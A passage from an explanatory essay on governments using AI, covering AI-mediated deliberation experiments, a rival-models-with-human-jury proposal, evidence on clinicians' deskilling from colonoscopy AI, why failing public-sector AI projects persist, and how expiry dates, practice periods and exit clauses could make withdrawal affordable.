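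4. The participants rank those drafts and criticise the winner. The system then produces revised statements, and they vote again.

In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and groups ended up less divided. The machine wrote a statement in seconds, while the mediators took minutes. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes the final trial, a virtual assembly with a representative British sample. The assembly met for an hour a week for three weeks in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions, including whether to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country. Groups of four or five spent about 15 minutes on each question. They heard no experts and did no fact-finding, so the trial tested whether people could find common ground, not whether they could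 reach an informed view.

The machine at first weighted majority and minority opinions by how many people held them. After the critiques, it gave minority opinions more weight than their numbers alone would justify. Tessler and colleagues note that its designers can change this weighting through the voting rule. An earlier version could count everyone's preferences equally or consider only the person who disagreed most. An engineer could therefore determine how much protection a minority gets by leaving a setting at its default, as the supplier's engineer did in the transport ministry example.

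Another experiment, reported in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), gives some idea of the size of such effects. Some participants reflected on an issue with an AI's guidance before discussing it. Discussion then reduced the distance between the most extreme opinions in their groups by 0.56 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.45 in groups that used a static version of the exercise and 0.37 in the remaining groups. The overall direction of opinion change didn't differ between the three, which suggests that the AI wasn't steering people. Opinions can converge because people understand each other better or because a dissenter gives in.

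*AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) tested an AI interviewer and a display of other people's views and experiences. People who saw the display understood other perspectives better, but their support for the policies didn't change. Better understanding could still be valuable if it helps the losing side accept the result. However, in a survey experiment with 1,850 Germans, people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would facilitate it, and they expected such a discussion to be worse.

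A government that simulated a citizens' assembly to save time would give the public no say, even if the simulation were perfect. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested how closely a simulation matched a real South Korean assembly from 2017, which considered whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The researchers built AI agents from real survey responses and had them debate in 83 groups of six. The agents matched neither the opinions that the real participants started with nor the way those opinions changed.

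### Rival models with a human jury

The 2025 essay *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*, by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, proposes another way to combine human judgement with AI's speed. Rival models answer many questions, people carefully judge a small random sample, and the models that best match those judgements get the most influence over the remaining answers.

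Suppose a council has 10,000 housing applications to rank. Four models each rank all of them, and a jury of residents compares 200 pairs of applicants without seeing the models' answers. The council then uses the model that agrees with the jury most often. No supplier can rely on keeping the contract. Residents only have to judge cases, which most people find easier than setting a number like *w* in the fraud formula.

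Whoever selects the jury and words its question holds most of the power. The jury also has to judge a large sample of pairs. If one model agrees with the jury on 84 per cent of the 200 pairs and another on 80 per cent, the difference could easily be luck, and the jury might have to judge several hundred more to be sure. Suppliers would learn to predict what jurors like, including their prejudices. Competition between the four models wouldn't help if they all missed the same kind of hardship.

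The main trial of the idea, Deep Funding, divides grants between open-source software projects. It provides little evidence of how well the design would work for housing, where losing applicants have legal rights that a jury can't override just by voting.

### Whether officials can still do the work

People who stop practising a skill may lose it, and a government whose staff have lost the skill can't easily do without the model. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, and doctors used it for some patients but not others. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

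*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews results from 19 experienced doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Working without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth or cancer in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The true fall is probably between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

The study can't prove that AI caused this fall. The patients in the two periods differed somewhat, and Zhou notes that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, after the AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that someone with 27 years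 of experience could lose a skill in three months.

A larger Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

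| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | not part of this comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced Norwegian doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers detected no change in either group's performance from before the doctors had AI to afterwards. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies' results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, and that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

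*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) rates the Polish finding as a signal from one study, which seems right. Avoiding AI for the sake of practice might also mean losing its benefits. The same review cites a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening in which AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by 44 per cent.

There is less evidence from offices, and nobody seems to have run a comparable trial with caseworkers. The closest example may be an accounting firm that Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied. When the firm stopped using software that had automated part of its bookkeeping, it found that staff had lost much of their ability to do that work.

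Staff who never learned to do the work without AI may be a bigger problem than staff who have lost the skill. Every doctor in the Norwegian trial had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began, but many caseworkers in an office with high turnover may have started after the AI tools arrived.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents an extreme version of this worry, using a mathematical model in which people learn in proportion to the skill they still have. In the model, a society that delegates a task for ten years would need centuries of practice to recover its skill. The paper describes its thresholds as untested, and this prediction is hard to believe for casework, which offices routinely teach to beginners. But teaching would be much slower if the experienced caseworkers had left and the manuals were ten years out of date.

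### Why failed projects continue

A government may keep a system that doesn't work well enough to rely on. The University of Eastern Finland's *Generative AI projects persist in public administration* summarises nearly a year and a half of fieldwork by Marta Choroszewicz and Antti Rannisto, who followed a team building a chatbot-style tool to help benefits staff navigate long, constantly changing guidance. The tool was never accurate or consistent enough, but the project continued.

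The researchers identified nine justifications that kept the project going. Five were about the tool: it would be efficient, save money, improve staff well-being, make decisions fairer, and be something people wanted. The other four were about the process, such as the value of moving fast and experimenting. Together they made it almost impossible to judge the project a failure. If the tool gave a wrong answer, that counted as something the team had learned. If it still gave wrong answers after another round of tests, that was taken to mean that staff needed better AI skills or the organisation needed to change. The claims specialists who would use the tool had little authority over it.

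This is one project in one country. The justifications weren't absurd, since early versions of useful software often fail and staff sometimes need training. But the same reasons would apply however badly the tool performed. The team could have avoided this problem by agreeing at the start to stop if, for example, the tool still got more than 5 per cent of test questions wrong after six months.

Systems that work can be even harder to remove. Peterson points out that after a temporary crisis has expanded the use of AI, later governments inherit a working system and have to pay for every change to it. Suppose a crisis has raised the risk of abuse to 47 per cent, and a new government would accept 30. Spending £10 million on repairs, such as separating the reviewers from the minister's staff, lowers the risk to 35 per cent. If getting below 30 would cost another £40 million, the government may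 well stop at 35, even though it would never have built such a system from scratch. Peterson expects the largest systems to be the least likely to return to a safe level of risk.

### Systems that governments did withdraw

England withdrew a grading algorithm in four days in 2020. The government had cancelled A-level exams, which decide university places, because of the pandemic, so the exam regulator used a statistical model to set grades. The model put about 39 per cent of them below teachers' recommendations. Students protested, and the government gave them their teachers' grades instead.

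Several things made the withdrawal possible. Hundreds of thousands of students got their results on the same morning, and each could compare them with what a teacher had expected, so the harm was obvious at once. Those harmed included families politicians were keen not to upset. Most importantly, the teachers' grades were already on file and could be used instead. But using them raised the share of entries awarded an A or A* to about 38 per cent, from about 25 per cent the year before, and left some universities with too many students.

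Amsterdam could also drop its welfare fraud model easily because it had only run a trial, and the old process still existed. Zhou describes a similar decision at a Stanford endoscopy unit, which tried an AI tool for three months. Doctors found growths in 40.1 per cent of examinations with the tool and 41.8 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the unit stopped using the tool.

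In all three places, people could compare the system with an alternative and go back to that alternative. Welfare claimants wrongly flagged by a faulty fraud model have neither advantage. Their letters arrive on different days, they don't know one another, and the office may no longer have staff who can do the work by hand.

### Making withdrawal affordable

An expiry date would end a system's authorisation after, say, three years unless the legislature renewed it. Supporters would then have to show that the system works, and critics would no longer need the votes to stop it. If an independent evaluation every three years costs £300,000 and the system saves £5 million a year, the evaluation takes 2 per cent of the savings. For a tool that saves £50,000 a year, the evaluation would cost twice what the tool saves over the three years, so expiry dates make sense only for large or risky systems.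 Renewal can also become a formality, because a legislature that faces 40 renewals in one week, with no alternative to any of the systems, will probably approve them all. It could spread out the dates and refuse to consider a renewal without a tested plan for stopping the system.

Regular practice makes such a plan realistic. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* compares office workers with pilots, who must regularly fly without autopilot, and argues that employers should require similar practice. If British caseworkers handled a random 5 per cent of asylum interviews without the AI summary, they would handle about 880 cases a month this way, at Illingworth's estimate. At an extra 23 minutes each, these cases would add roughly 340 hours of work, enough for just over two full-time caseworkers. The department could also fairly compare decisions made with and without the tool.

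But the people in those cases might get worse decisions. In the food stamp experiment, caseworkers with the best chatbots were much more accurate than those without one. An office can reduce this harm by running the model after the official has decided and reviewing the case if the two disagree. This would take a little more time, but everyone would still get some benefit from the model.

Once a year, the office could also switch the system off for a week. If the office normally completes 4,000 claims a week and manages 2,500 without the model, each week of a real shutdown would add 1,500 to the backlog. The minister and the supplier would then both know how much disruption a withdrawal would cause. If it would be more than the government could tolerate, the government would learn this before it needed to withdraw the system.

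An office can't move to another supplier without its own records, so its contract should give it the right to take its case files, prompts, settings, logs and test questions in a form that another system can read, and to keep using the old system for a year while it moves. Suppliers may charge more for these terms. Few would hand over a leading model itself, so a ministry that wants that much independence would have to download a model and run it on its own computers, even if that model is less capable. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that large AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, so a government with a good exit clause could still have to pay for damage the system causes.

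To protect people at the moment of decision, Niu wants software to pause before a high-stakes approval until the official has asked for more evidence, inspected the sources or written down a reason. Agencies and companies that compete on speed are unlikely to do this voluntarily, so Niu would require it through procurement standards and regulations. The required task matters more than the wait, because a minister can wait two days and still not read the file.

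### When slowness does the harm

A slower government also hurts people. A family waiting for its first benefit payment can fall behind on rent, and patients waited for kidneys during the 20 years it took to agree on a fairer formula. Defenders of AI in government are right that critics often overlook the harm from delay when they count the harm from a bad system.

One partial solution is to delay only decisions that take something away and are hard to reverse. Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions a month, and 200 of them would end someone's income. Pausing those 200 for two days, while still paying each person £20 a day, would cost £8,000. Pausing all 10,000 would also make the other 9,800 people wait two days for no benefit. An office could also let a model approve straightforward claims immediately and keep the slower process for refusals.

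Green's review before adoption is harder to defend on these grounds, because it delays good systems as well as bad ones. Suppose the review takes nine months and a good model would prevent 200 wrong decisions a month. The delay would then allow 1,800 wrong decisions. A bad model that caused 200 wrong decisions a month and, like Robodebt, ran for about four years before anyone stopped it would cause 9,600. A review that always catches bad models therefore prevents more harm than it causes if the chance that the model is bad is above about 16 per cent. The chance is probably lower than that for a well-tested tool for sorting letters, but the record in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan suggests that it is higher for a new fraud-detection system.

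The comparison also depends on how quickly a government can stop a bad system. If it could do so within three months, a bad model would cause only 600 wrong decisions, and the nine-month review would be worthwhile only if at least three-quarters of proposed models were bad. So a government that has kept its staff in practice and its old process running has less reason to delay adopting AI.

It could also run a small trial during the review, while the old process handles most cases. Some people would benefit sooner, and the reviewers would have real results to examine. The trial would need a fixed end date and a standard for success that the project team can't change, or it could go on as long as the one in Finland.
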